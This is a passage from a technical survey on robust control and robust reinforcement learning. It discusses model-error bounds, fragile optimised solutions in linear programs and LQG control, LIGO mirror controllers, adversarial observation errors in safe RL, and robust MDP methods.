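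*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives a version of the lemma that removes the first of these exaggerations by replacing the largest error in any state with an average weighted by the policy's occupancy measure. On the edge route, the ten exposed cells together account for less than 9% of that measure, and the bound drops to 16.3, almost exactly the rise when a fall is permanent. The bound is still a hundred times too high when a fall carries a one-time penalty of 1, because it is based on the worst case for what follows an error.

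Total variation also doesn't measure how far apart the predicted and actual states are. If the braking robot decelerates at 1.99 metres per second squared in reality and 2 in a noiseless simulator, it ends each step in a slightly different place from the one predicted. The two outcomes don't overlap, so τ = 1, and even Lobel and Parr's bound is 99 out of 100 for a difference of a few millimetres. For continuous systems, Dann and colleagues therefore recommend measures that include this distance, such as the Wasserstein distance. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Wasserstein distance to bound the real-world cost of a policy trained on randomised simulators.

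Weighting errors by how often the policy visits each state usually lowers the bound, but optimisation can raise it. A policy trained in a simulator tends to end up in states where the simulator predicts better outcomes than really occur. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy then learns to use repeatedly. The average error on an earlier dataset is therefore a poor guide to the error along the new policy's path.

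In experiments by Dann and colleagues, a learned simulator of a pendulum, fitted for average accuracy, had a prediction error of 0.055 overall but 0.178 in the regions where small errors matter most. A simulator trained on data from policies that sought out its mistakes had a higher overall error, 0.076, but an error of only 0.081 in those regions. Dann and colleagues also trained new policies entirely inside learned simulators for four control tasks, then ran them in the original environments. When the simulators were built on data from reward-maximising policies, as is conventional, the new policies failed to achieve meaningful performance on three of the four tasks. When the data came from policies that sought out the simulator's mistakes, the new policies came close to the optimum on all four. The original environments were themselves physics simulators, so these results don't cover the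 errors of physics engines.

The simulator may overestimate the value of the policy chosen with it and underestimate the value of the policy that is really best, each by as much as the bound. Lobel and Parr conclude that the chosen policy can therefore fall short of the real optimum by up to twice the bound, or 18 in the example with τ = 0.001.

### Ninety linear programs

These bounds limit the damage a model error could do, but they don't show how much damage small errors actually do to optimised solutions. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, studied this for 90 problems from NETLIB, a public collection of industrial and academic linear programs. A linear program optimises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. If it has an optimum, it usually has one at a corner of the permitted region, where several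 constraints have zero margin.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski solved each problem with CPLEX, randomly changed the uncertain coefficients by up to 0.01%, and checked whether the original solution still met the constraints. They treated a coefficient as uncertain only if it looked like a measurement or an estimate. They left all equality constraints unchanged, along with simple coefficients in the inequalities, such as whole numbers and fractions with a denominator of at most 100.

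In 13 of the 90 problems, the old solution now violated at least one constraint by more than 50% of its limit, the constraint's right-hand side (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, *Robust Optimization*, 2009). In 6 of those 13, the violation exceeded 100%. The worst violation was 210,000%, in PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints.

One constraint in PILOT4 illustrates how a tiny change can have such a large effect. It requires a sum of terms to be at least 23.4, and the optimal solution meets it exactly. The published coefficients show that this 23.4 is the difference between a single term of about 104,958, whose coefficient is exactly 1, and seven uncertain terms that add up to about 104,935. A change of 0.1% in the seven terms shifts their total by up to 105, which is 450% of the required value. When Ben-Tal and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of changes within 0.1%,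 about half violated the constraint . In 18% of the draws the violation was larger than 150%. (The 2002 article prints 0.01% for this example, but the coefficients produce a violation of 450% only at 0.1%.)

None of the other 77 problems had a violation above 50%, even though their solutions were also optimal and most were presumably at corners too. The size of a violation therefore depends on how sensitive the constraint is to changes in the data. The most sensitive constraints are those like the one in PILOT4, where large quantities almost cancel.

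The remedy was to solve each problem again, requiring every constraint to hold for all coefficients within a given range. For the constraint in PILOT4 and a range of 0.1%, that means subtracting 0.1% of the size of each uncertain term and requiring the remainder to be at least 23.4. A second version used a multiple of the standard deviation, like the k above, and gave fairly similar results. Protecting against errors of 0.1%, ten times the size of those that had broken the 13 solutions, never made the objective more than 1% worse.

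The numbers for PILOT4 help explain why the margin requires so little sacrifice. A margin of 105 is about four and a half times the limit of 23.4, but only a thousandth of the quantities on either side of the subtraction, so small adjustments to those quantities can probably provide it.

Robustness sometimes requires a larger sacrifice in error-free performance than this. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also designed an antenna made of 40 concentric rings, choosing a weight for each ring so that the antenna responded strongly in one range of directions and weakly elsewhere. In the optimal design, the unwanted response was at most 0.018, compared with about 1 in the intended directions. Random errors of 0.1% in the weights raised it to between 97 and 536. A robust design kept it below 0.066 under the same errors, and at about 0.071 or less when the errors reached 2%. Without any errors, the robust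 design's unwanted response was 0.065, more than three times that of the original, although no one could have built the original precisely enough to get 0.018.

A truss, a framework of thin bars, that was optimized for one load bent 17 times as much, by the measure used in the design, under a stray load only 1% as strong. Making the design robust again sacrificed little performance. The robust truss was 0.24% worse under the intended load, and it did almost as well under every other load in the range Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had allowed for.

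The percentages from NETLIB don't apply directly to trained policies. In the linear program for a constrained MDP, the transition probabilities appear in equality constraints, which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski did not perturb. Their solutions were also fixed before the true data were known, whereas a policy observes the state at every step and may be able to correct for some of the error. The robot at the dock could brake harder if its sensors showed early enough that it was slowing too little.

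## What happens when the policy must estimate its distance from the boundary?

A policy can correct only the errors that its sensors detect, and sensors also have errors. A constant bias shifts every reading by the same amount, while random noise shifts readings by varying amounts that average to zero.

Suppose the parking robot has its best margin of 3.46 centimetres and a stopping error of 1 centimetre, and measures its distance to the edge with a sensor. If the sensor always overstates the distance by 1 centimetre, the robot parks 1 centimetre too close. This has the same effect as moving the edge 1 centimetre closer, so the failure rate rises from 0.027% to 0.7%. If the sensor instead has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, the noise and the stopping error combine into a spread of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41 centimetres, and the failure rate again rises to 0.7%.

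Averaging several readings reduces noise but not bias. With 4 readings per stop, the noise falls by half and the failure rate drops to 0.1%. With 100 readings, the rate is almost back at its original level. With the biased sensor, the failure rate stays at 0.7% however many readings the robot takes.

Bias and noise also have different effects during training. A robot that trains with the noisy sensor learns a wider margin, 4.75 centimetres by the formula in the previous section. One that trains with a biased sensor learns to offset the bias and keeps its margin of 3.46 centimetres. But if that sensor read 2 centimetres too short and a technician recalibrates it before deployment, the robot parks 2 centimetres closer to the edge than it did in training and goes over on 7% of stops.

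On real machines, a bias may occur together with other shifts. The LIGO observatories detect gravitational waves by using a laser to measure tiny changes in the lengths of two long arms. Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, explain that the mirrors absorb a little of the beam's 300 to 500 kilowatts. The heat distorts the mirrors, which offsets the sensor signals and changes the mirrors' resonant frequencies. The effects of bias and noise can also multiply. If the beam hits a mirror away from its axis of rotation, small random rotations look like changes in arm length, and the false signal grows with the offset.

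A moving robot can't average its readings indefinitely, as a parked one can, because old readings describe where it used to be. It needs an estimator, a program that predicts how the state has changed and corrects the prediction with each new reading. The prediction comes from the nominal dynamics model, so an error in that model affects the robot's estimate of its position as well as its choice of action.

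### Control with full knowledge of the state

Control engineers worked out the consequences for systems with linear dynamics. Their failure boundary is the loss of stability, beyond which small deviations from the target grow. They measure the distance to it in two ways. The gain margin is the factor by which the actuator's strength can differ from the model before the system becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the system can tolerate, measured in degrees, where a full cycle is 360 degrees.

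The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the best policy for such a system when the cost is quadratic in the state and the action and the policy receives the exact state. Its margins are large. According to an emailed answer by Postlethwaite (2000), it tolerates, at each actuator, any increase in gain, a gain reduction of at least 50%, or a phase shift of at least 60 degrees in either direction. These figures apply to continuous-time control, and a digital controller approaches them as its sampling rate rises.

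A system with two states shows where the guarantee comes from:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

Here u is the action, w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and m is the actuator's real gain, which is 1 in the model. Without control, any deviation grows. The cost is the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q sets how heavily deviations count. The best policy is

u = −f(x₁ + x₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q)

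Under this policy, deviations die out if both roots of s² + (mf − 2)s + 1 have negative real parts, which happens whenever mf is above 2. Since f is at least 4, the actuator can lose half its strength, and m has no upper limit. With q = 1, the system is stable for every m above 0.47.

### Doyle's example

Now suppose the policy receives only a noisy measurement of the first state, y = x₁ + v, where the noise v has intensity 1. The optimal solution, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, adds an estimator called a Kalman filter and applies the LQR policy to its estimates. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) used this system to show that LQG control has no guaranteed margins.

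The filter keeps an estimate of each state, x̂₁ and x̂₂, and corrects both in proportion to the gap between the measurement and its prediction:

dx̂₁/dt = x̂₁ + x̂₂ + d(y − x̂₁)

dx̂₂/dt = x̂₂ + u + d(y − x̂₁)

The best correction gain is d = 2 + √(4 + σ), and the best action is u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂), with the same f as before. The filter is built on the model, so its second equation contains u where the real system has m·u.

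The two states and two estimates now form a single system with four variables. It is stable if all four roots of a fourth-degree polynomial have negative real parts, and that requires every coefficient to be positive. The constant term is

1 + (1 − m)·d·f

so the system is unstable if m exceeds 1 + 1/(d·f). With q = σ = 1, the product d·f is about 17.9 and the limit is 1.056. At the lower end, the full stability test fails at 0.921. An actuator that is 6% too strong or 8% too weak therefore destabilises the system. If it is too strong, the state drifts away steadily, and if it is too weak, the state swings back and forth in growing oscillations. The system also tolerates only 9 degrees of phase lag, compared with 62 degrees for the LQR policy with the same q.

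| q and σ | LQR: stable for m above | LQG: stable for m between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.921 and 1.056 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.938 and 1.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.973 and 1.0009 |

As q and σ grow, LQR tolerates ever weaker actuators, while the range of actuator strengths that LQG tolerates shrinks towards zero. The product d·f is at least 16 for any q and σ, so this LQG controller can't tolerate an actuator more than 6.25% too strong.

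### Why the optimiser accepts so little margin

LQG control minimises a cost averaged over random disturbances and measurement noise, calculated with m = 1. At that value, (1 − m)·d·f is zero and the constant term is 1, however large d and f are. When disturbances are strong and deviations count heavily, raising d and f lowers the calculated cost, but the calculation doesn't include the resulting loss of margin. The fragility resembles that of PILOT4, the linear program in which two large sums almost cancelled. Here d·f and m·d·f cancel to leave a constant term of 1, and when d and f are large, a small error in m is enough to reduce that term to zero.

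At the upper limit, the system can come to rest away from its target. The first state is then m·u and the second is −m·u, so they sum to zero. The filter estimates the first state as u because its model has a gain of 1. The estimate differs from the state by 5.6% of u, and the filter treats this difference like any other unexpected measurement. The correction is exactly large enough to keep the action at u, which holds the state where it is. With a slightly stronger actuator, the state moves further from the target.

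An LQR policy avoids this because it acts on the true state, which already includes the faulty actuator's effects, while an LQG policy has to infer those effects with a model that doesn't include the fault.

Engineers can sometimes recover the margin by designing the filter for a disturbance far larger than the real one, which makes the filter rely less on its own predictions. Whether this works depends on where the disturbance enters. If it acts only on the second state, the one the actuator pushes, and q = 1, raising the assumed σ from 1 to a million widens the stable range from 0.91–1.08 to 0.52–6.05. In Doyle's system, where the same disturbance acts on both states, raising σ never recovers the margin.

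### Restoring margin during training

LQG control is a special case of reinforcement learning with incomplete observations, so a training algorithm that works well should arrive at the same fragile controller. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a digital version of Doyle's system with q = σ = 1,000. Their policy had four adjustable parameters and no built-in model. They improved it by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points. (To save time, they calculated the expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from simulated runs.)

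| Controller | Cost | Stable for m between | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG | 137,300 | 0.980 and 1.0007 | 0.07° |
| Best trained policy | 148,800 | 0.963 and 1.011 | 0.33° |

The trained policy has a cost about 8% above the optimum and fails if the actuator is just over 1% too strong. Imperfect optimisation left it some extra margin, but far too little to be useful. The constrained policies that settled below their budgets also gained some margin this way.

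In a second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, a policy's reward gave almost no indication of its margin. Venkataraman and Seiler trained 25 policies with costs 4% to 18% above the optimum. They measured robustness by the disk margin, a single factor that covers combined changes in gain and phase. It ranged from 1.013 to 1.31, so the least robust policy could tolerate a gain error of little more than 1% and the most robust about 30%. The optimal controller's disk margin was 1.009.

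Venkataraman and Seiler propose multiplying the policy's action during training by a random factor m, drawn between 1 − b and 1 + b. This amounts to domain randomisation of a single parameter, the actuator gain. A policy that works only at m = 1 now performs badly in many training runs, so the reward reflects the loss of stability. They tried values of b up to 0.4 on both systems, and both the disk margin and the cost rose with b.

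More random disturbance during training would not have had the same effect. On Doyle's system, the margins shrink as the disturbance grows, which Venkataraman and Seiler call counterintuitive. The disturbance does not depend on the policy's actions, and the best response to a larger one is a more aggressive controller. But the effect of an actuator gain error is proportional to the action, so a more aggressive controller amplifies it. To get margin against a particular kind of error, the designer has to include that error in training.

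### Two studies of LIGO's mirrors

LIGO's mirrors hang from pendulums, and feedback loops keep them aligned. The alignment sensors are reliable at frequencies below a few hertz, but between 10 and 30 hertz their noise is orders of magnitude larger than the signal from the mirrors' motion. A controller that reacts to this noise shakes the mirrors and hides gravitational waves, but one that reacts too little to the sensors leaves the mirrors exposed to slow ground motion.

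In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) computed the best possible linear controllers for one alignment loop at the LIGO observatory in Hanford, Washington. They scored each controller by how much the mirrors still moved and by how much its noise shortened the distance at which LIGO can detect merging neutron stars. They then solved the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem for a range of relative weights on these two scores.

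Several of the LQG controllers beat the existing hand-tuned one on both scores. All of them had phase margins below 10 degrees, although engineers usually treat 30 degrees as the minimum. The margins shrank as MacMillan and McCuller put more weight on detection distance. Since the mirrors' optical and mechanical properties drift, a controller with such a small margin could lose stability during normal operation.

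MacMillan and McCuller therefore repeated the optimisation with a limit on how strongly the loop may amplify a signal. Let G be the factor by which a signal changes on one trip through the controller and the mirror system. The new requirement is

|G / (1 − G)| ≤ γ at every frequency

If G is close to 1, a signal returns almost unchanged and reinforces itself, and the ratio becomes very large. At the frequency where the size of G is 1, the ratio is roughly one divided by the phase margin in radians. Limiting the ratio to γ therefore guarantees a phase margin of about 1/γ radians. A 45-degree margin requires a γ of about 1.27.

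For every choice of weights, the noise rose as the required phase margin increased, and the largest margins the method reached were around 45 degrees. Controllers with the same phase margin as the hand-tuned one still beat it. They could reduce the loss of detection distance by about a factor of ten and the remaining mirror motion by about a factor of four. The margin requirement therefore removed only part of the improvement, probably because the hand-tuned controller was well short of the best performance possible at its own margin.

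MacMillan and McCuller calculated all of these results using a model they fitted to measurements from Hanford. The hand-tuned controller ran on the detector during LIGO's fourth observing run, but they report no test of the new controllers on the detector. An error in the model could change both the margins and the noise.

Buchli and colleagues did run a new controller on a detector, using it for a related loop at LIGO's other observatory, in Livingston, Louisiana. They trained a neural network by reinforcement learning in a linear simulator, randomly varying the frequency of the mirrors' instability and the strength of the ground motion. On 5 December 2024, the network controlled the loop alone for more than ten minutes. It reduced the control noise between 10 and 30 hertz by a factor of more than 30. Including tests in April and August, the team's networks ran on the instrument for well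 over an hour in total.

Buchli and colleagues also optimised linear controllers for this loop, and these performed about as well in simulation. The team judged them unfit for the observatory because they were unstable on their own and reacted very aggressively to disturbances. The existing Livingston controller has a phase margin of 15 to 20 degrees and a gain margin of about a factor of two. Getting even that much margin meant deliberately giving up performance, because the detector has to observe continuously. The network's successful runs show that it was stable under the conditions of those tests, including normal seismic activity, but not how much further the mirrors' behaviour could have drifted before the network failed.

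### Observation errors when a constraint is active

A safety constraint can remove the LQR guarantee even if the policy receives the exact state. In *Safe Stabilizing Linear Feedback*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) study linear policies that must satisfy such constraints in every state. Each independent constraint fixes the response of one combination of actuators, so the optimiser can adjust only the others. The usual margins may then fail, because an error can enter through a combination that the optimiser doesn't control. For a simulated aircraft with a limit on its roll rate, they instead required a minimum margin when they computed the policy. This requirement guaranteed stability for gains between 0.83 and 1.25 and phase shifts of up to 11.5 degrees, and the policy's actual margins were considerably larger.

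*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) points out that if the best policy allowed under a cost constraint uses its whole budget, any observation error that raises its expected cost breaks the constraint.

If a policy is the best one its budget permits, any sensor error that raises its reward must also put it over budget. With the faulty sensor, it behaves like a different policy with a perfect sensor, and any policy that earns more than the best permitted one must be over budget. An operator who watches only the reward would see an improvement.

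Liu and colleagues also bound the damage from a wrong observation in a single state. If the observation is off by at most ε, then

increase in expected cost ≤ 2LεC · (p + γ/(1 − γ))

where L is how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, C is the highest cost per step, p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step, and γ is again the discount factor. They conclude from p that a policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. With γ = 0.99, however, the second term in the brackets is 99 and p is at most 1, so extra distance barely lowers this bound. A policy that reacts less sharply to small changes in its observations lowers it much more.

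In experiments by Liu and colleagues, simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants" learned two tasks. One rewarded them for moving fast but required them to stay below a speed limit and between two boundaries. The other rewarded them for following a circle that lay partly outside the permitted area. The researchers then gave the trained policies false observations. At each step, they chose the error within a small range that most increased the predicted reward. They also trained new policies under these errors.

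| Task | Reward without errors: standard training | Reward without errors: robust training | Cost with errors: standard training | Cost with errors: robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 561 | 498 | 184 | 0.04 |
| Drone, running | 346 | 226 | 79 | 6.6 |
| Ant, running | 703 | 596 | 121 | 1.6 |
| Car, circle | 447 | 275 | 89 | 1.7 |
| Drone, circle | 707 | 358 | 20 | 2.4 |
| Ant, circle | 187 | 123 | 81 | 3.0 |

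Without errors, the standard policies had costs between 0 and 4.6. The false observations raised the cost sharply in all six tasks and also raised the reward in four. Robust training removed most of the extra cost, but it lowered the error-free reward by 11% to 49%, a much larger loss than the 1% that was enough to protect the NETLIB linear programs.

The running car also shows that an unspent budget can be a poor measure of margin. The car incurs a cost at every step it spends above the speed limit and none below it, so it could have averaged only 0.16 without errors while running just under the limit. The cost of 184 under false observations hardly varied between runs, so the car was probably speeding for most of each one. The relevant margin was the gap between the car's speed and the limit, and the cost gives no information about that gap until the car exceeds the limit.

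These are worst-case errors, and ordinary sensor noise would rarely do as much harm. An error chosen only to change the policy's actions as much as possible, and applied only in risky states, raised the running car's cost to just 3.7. A constant bias could come closer to the worst case, because a speed sensor that always reads low would push the car towards the limit at every step. Training with random noise may offer little protection against such a bias. When Liu and colleagues trained the running car with random observation errors from the same range, its cost under the worst-case errors was still 184.

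## Can a policy be planned against the worst plausible dynamics?

Liu and colleagues made their policies safer by training them under the worst observation errors within a small range. A robust MDP applies the same idea to the dynamics. Instead of a single P, the designer specifies an uncertainty set U, which contains all the transition probabilities that might plausibly apply at deployment, and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

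max over π of [ min over P in U of R(π, P) ]

The policy comes first, and the worst P depends on it. Researchers often describe the problem as a game against an imaginary adversary, who sees the policy and then picks the member of U under which it earns least. (The worst case here concerns reward. A separate safety budget needs a worst case of its own.)

Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973, and most later work builds on the 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), bring together the main results. U usually contains every P within some distance of the nominal one, and that distance is the radius of the set.

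### A larger set does not always add margin

In the route example, an agent takes either an edge route past ten exposed cells or a detour that always loses 4 points. In each exposed cell, it slips off a cliff with probability p and loses 100 points. Suppose the simulator has p = 0.001 and the designer allows for any p from 0 up to some limit. The edge route then does worst when p is at that limit.

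| Highest p in the set | Worst-case cost of the edge route | Robust choice | Expected cost if p is really 0.001 | Expected cost if p is really 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0 | Edge | 1.0 | 18.3 |
| 0.003 | 3.0 | Edge | 1.0 | 18.3 |
| 0.005 | 4.9 | Detour | 4 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 18.3 | Detour | 4 | 4 |

Raising the limit from 0.001 to 0.003 triples the worst-case loss on the edge route, but the agent still walks along the edge. At p = 0.02 it loses 18.3 points per crossing, the same as an agent that planned only for the simulator. The policy changes only when the limit passes the break-even point of 0.0041. Raising it further doesn't change the policy again, because there is no third route.

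The parking robot can choose any margin, so its margin grows steadily as the set grows. With a stopping error of 1 centimetre, its best margin was 3.46 centimetres. If the designer allows for an edge up to 1 centimetre closer, it becomes 4.46 centimetres. In either problem, the radius alone doesn't determine how much margin a robust policy has, so the designer must check what the policy does.

### Solving one state at a time

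Ordinary planning methods work because the best action in a state depends only on the values of the states that can follow. To keep this property, the adversary's problem must also split into separate parts. An uncertainty set that allows this is rectangular, and rectangularity has two common forms:

- In an (s, a)-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the transition probabilities for each combination of state and action separately.
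- In an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on one another.

The name comes from geometry. In a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, any permitted x can go with any permitted y, whereas in a circle an extreme x limits y to a narrow range.

For an (s, a)-rectangular set, the highest worst-case value of each state satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

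v(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

Here U(s, a) is the set of possible transition probabilities after action a in state s, and the sum runs over all next states s′. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. Robust value iteration solves the equation with the minimum by starting from any guess for v, inserting that guess on the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

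On the edge route, with p up to 0.005 and no discounting, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Start with a value of 0 everywhere. In each exposed cell, the adversary picks p = 0.005, so the first sweep gives

0.995 × 0 + 0.005 × (−100) = −0.5

In the second sweep, the last exposed cell stays at −0.5 because safe ground follows it. The other nine now lead to a cell worth −0.5, so their value becomes

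0.995 × (−0.5) + 0.005 × (−100) = −0.9975

After ten sweeps, the first exposed cell has reached −4.9. The detour is worth −4, so the robust policy takes the detour.

For s-rectangular sets the equation is similar, but the maximum runs over the probabilities of taking each action, and the adversary then makes one joint choice for all actions in that state. The best policy may have to randomise, which an (s, a)-rectangular set never requires. Grand-Clément also shows that an s-rectangular set must be convex (contain all mixtures of its members) to guarantee that some policy without memory is optimal.

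Some formulations let the adversary pick new dynamics at every step, though a real robot's mass doesn't change from one step to the next. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, rely on a result of Iyengar's: if the set of plausible dynamics is rectangular and the policy has no memory, this adversary can do no more damage than one who must fix the dynamics in advance.

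### What a rectangular set leaves out

To make a set rectangular, a designer may have to add dynamics that could never occur. One of Grand-Clément's examples can be pictured as a junction where an agent turns left or right. One path gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. Both lead back to the junction. The rewarded path never changes, but the designer doesn't know which it is, so the set contains two models.

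A policy without memory can do no better than toss a coin at every visit. With γ = 0.99, that guarantees a return of 24.9. A policy with memory tries one path, sees where it leads, and makes the right choice from then on, which guarantees 49.3.

Now let the left path lead to the reward with any probability q and the right path with probability 1 − q. This set is convex and s-rectangular. Its worst member is q = ½, where the agent has nothing to learn, and the best guarantee drops to 24.9. If the set must also be (s, a)-rectangular, the adversary can choose the two paths' probabilities separately and set both to 0, so the guarantee is 0. The designer knew that one path was good, but an (s, a)-rectangular set can't represent that knowledge.

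A rectangular set also loses knowledge that links different states. Suppose there is one puddle, in any of ten cells along the edge route. The agent slips with probability 0.02 in the wet cell and never slips elsewhere, so the edge route loses 2 points on average wherever the puddle is. The smallest rectangular set that includes all ten possibilities also includes a floor with ten puddles, where the edge route loses 18.3 points on average. Robust value iteration therefore sends the agent on the detour, which loses 4 points, even though the edge route would lose only 2. The edge route would still be slightly better than the detour with two puddles.

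Rectangularity did no harm in the earlier version of the route example. All ten cells had the same unknown p and the same worst value of p, so an adversary choosing separately for each cell would have chosen the same value every time. Rectangularity does harm when different states have different worst cases. For instance, a heavy load makes a robot slower to brake, while a light one may make it easier to push off course. A rectangular set includes a robot that is heavily loaded whenever it brakes and lightly loaded whenever something pushes it.

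### Planning without rectangularity

A designer could keep the exact set and give up rectangularity, but the problem is then hard to solve in general. Even if the set is convex and simple to describe, calculating the worst-case return of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means no known algorithm stays fast as the problem grows.

Grand-Clément adapts a proof that turns the calculation into a well-known puzzle about tours. An agent moves at random through a town with n intersections and one-way streets. It starts at home and earns 1 point whenever it is there. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each street and wants to keep the agent away from home for as long as possible. The probabilities on the streets leading into each intersection must add up to 1, as must those on the streets leading out, so the adversary's choices at different intersections are linked.

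Under this condition, the average time between visits home can't exceed n steps, and the return can't fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ). The adversary reaches that minimum only if the streets allow a tour that passes through every intersection exactly once and ends at home. Any method that always calculates the worst case quickly could therefore also quickly decide whether such a tour exists, which is the NP-hard Hamiltonian cycle problem. The agent in this proof has no decisions to make, so the difficulty comes entirely from finding the worst dynamics.

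A weaker condition than rectangularity cannot fully replace it either. Grand-Clément proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the correct worst-case return for every reward function, starting point and discount factor only if U becomes s-rectangular once all mixtures of its members are included. The equation treats each state separately, so it always gives the worst-case return for the smallest rectangular set containing U, which is why its answer assumes ten puddles when there is only one.

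Some problems can still be easy. With one puddle and two routes, for example, a designer can check all ten positions. Mannor, Mebel and Xu studied sets of this kind in their 2012 paper "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice". Zouitine and colleagues list several other attempts to link uncertainty across states or time steps, and report that the resulting policies are much less cautious.

### Approximating the worst case in deep reinforcement learning

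Robust value iteration needs a table of states and solves a minimisation for every entry. A walking robot has infinitely many states, and its simulator is a physics program, not a list of probabilities. Researchers who train neural networks for such robots therefore approximate the worst case.

In adversarial training, a second network learns to make the policy fail while the policy learns to withstand it. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), this adversary applies forces to the robot, such as a push on the foot of a one-legged hopper. In M2TD3, a later method, it chooses simulator parameters such as mass and friction. The two networks usually improve in small steps, and they can get stuck where no small change helps either, even though a very different disturbance would still make the policy fail. Some researchers train the policy against a population of adversaries to make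 this less likely.

Zouitine and colleagues avoid the two-player game. Their method, IWOCS, collects bad models one at a time:

1. Train an ordinary policy on one model and estimate the value of every action there.
2. Rate each action by its lowest value across all models collected so far, and choose the action with the highest rating.
3. Search the uncertainty set for the model in which the resulting policy does worst.
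4. If the policy's return there matches its rating, stop. Otherwise, add that model to the collection and train on it.

In the route example with p up to 0.005, the method could start at p = 0, where the edge loses nothing. The search then finds p = 0.005, where the edge loses 4.9 points. Training on that model gives the edge a rating of −4.9 and the detour a rating of −4, so the agent takes the detour. The detour loses 4 points at every p, which matches its rating, so the search ends with two models.

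Zouitine and colleagues tested this on a similar grid with three corridors, in which wind blows the agent back with probability α, α³ or α⁶. α could take 25 values between 0 and 0.5. IWOCS found the worst one after two rounds and arrived at the same value as robust value iteration. In general, though, the search is not guaranteed to find the true worst case.

Entropy regularisation, which many engineers already use for other reasons, provides some protection. It adds a bonus to the reward for keeping the choice of actions random, and the popular algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC) trains policies this way. Eysenbach and Levine proved that a policy trained with such a bonus on one model is also robust to a set of models around it. But the designer doesn't choose that set directly, and nothing ensures that it contains the changes that will occur at deployment. This protection may also depend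 on keeping the bonus in place, because the algorithm of Fox and colleagues, which also favoured random actions, became less cautious near the cliff as the weight on randomness shrank.

### Making bad outcomes more likely

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, start from a set defined by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The set contains every P whose divergence from the nominal P̂ is at most ε, separately for each state and action. The lowest expected value of the next state within this set is

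max over η ≥ 0 of [ −(1/η) · ln E(e^(−ηV)) − ε/η ]

where V is the value of the next state and E is the average under P̂. Instead of searching through all distributions in the set, an algorithm only has to find the single number η. The worst distribution multiplies the nominal probability of each next state by e^(−ηV) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. States with low values therefore become more likely.

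On the edge route, a fall is worth about 100 points less than a safe step. Setting η = 0.014 therefore makes a fall about four times (e^1.4) as likely relative to a safe step, which raises a nominal slip probability of 0.001 to about 0.004. This value is close to the point where the robust policy switches to the detour, and it corresponds to a radius ε of about 0.0027. Few engineers could judge from experience whether that radius represents a lot of uncertainty about a floor.

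A KL set also excludes any outcome that the simulator treats as impossible. If nothing ever slips in the simulator, the nominal probability of a fall is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero, so the set contains no slippery floors however large ε is. This is a practical problem because many simulators are deterministic. Kim and Sreenath address it by combining simulators that differ in physical parameters such as mass and friction. Their method, RAPO, gives more weight to the simulators in which the current policy does badly, and a second network predicts η for each situation.

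Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take a trained policy and a learned model of its environment, and have the system plan a few steps ahead before each action. At every planned step, the algorithm shifts the predicted next state towards one with a lower value, up to a fixed distance. Engineers can therefore choose this distance at deployment, without retraining.

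The radius matters here too. In a simulated hopper with a changed body mass, larger radii made the system more robust up to a range of about 0.045 to 0.075, but performance declined at 0.12. Errors in the learned model can also limit performance. In one test on a simulated arm, the system did worse than the original policy after Herremans and colleagues removed a rule that stopped planning wherever several learned models disagreed. They valued each predicted state under nominal dynamics because getting its robust value would have required more training, so the method has no formal worst-case guarantee when it plans more than one step ahead.

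### Scores with and without a shift

A score under changed conditions means little unless the test specifies what changed and whether the policy had trained for it. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *Robust-Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, to standardise such tests. Testers can disturb the agent's observations, rewards or actions, or the environment itself, for example by changing the wind, gravity or the length of a robot's torso. The disturbances can be random or adversarial, and can occur at every step or only occasionally. They can be present in both training and testing, or only in testing. The second setting better tests a policy's margin against an unforeseen shift. Gu and colleagues found significant weaknesses in all the algorithms they ran, including those designed for robustness.

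Kim and Sreenath tested five training methods on a simulated quadrotor that had to move a cable-suspended payload along a set path. Under nominal conditions, the payload weighed up to 0.25 kilograms and the cable was up to 0.5 metres long. In the shifted test, the payload weighed 0.5 kilograms, the cable was 1 metre long, and the random forces on the quadrotor could be twice as large.

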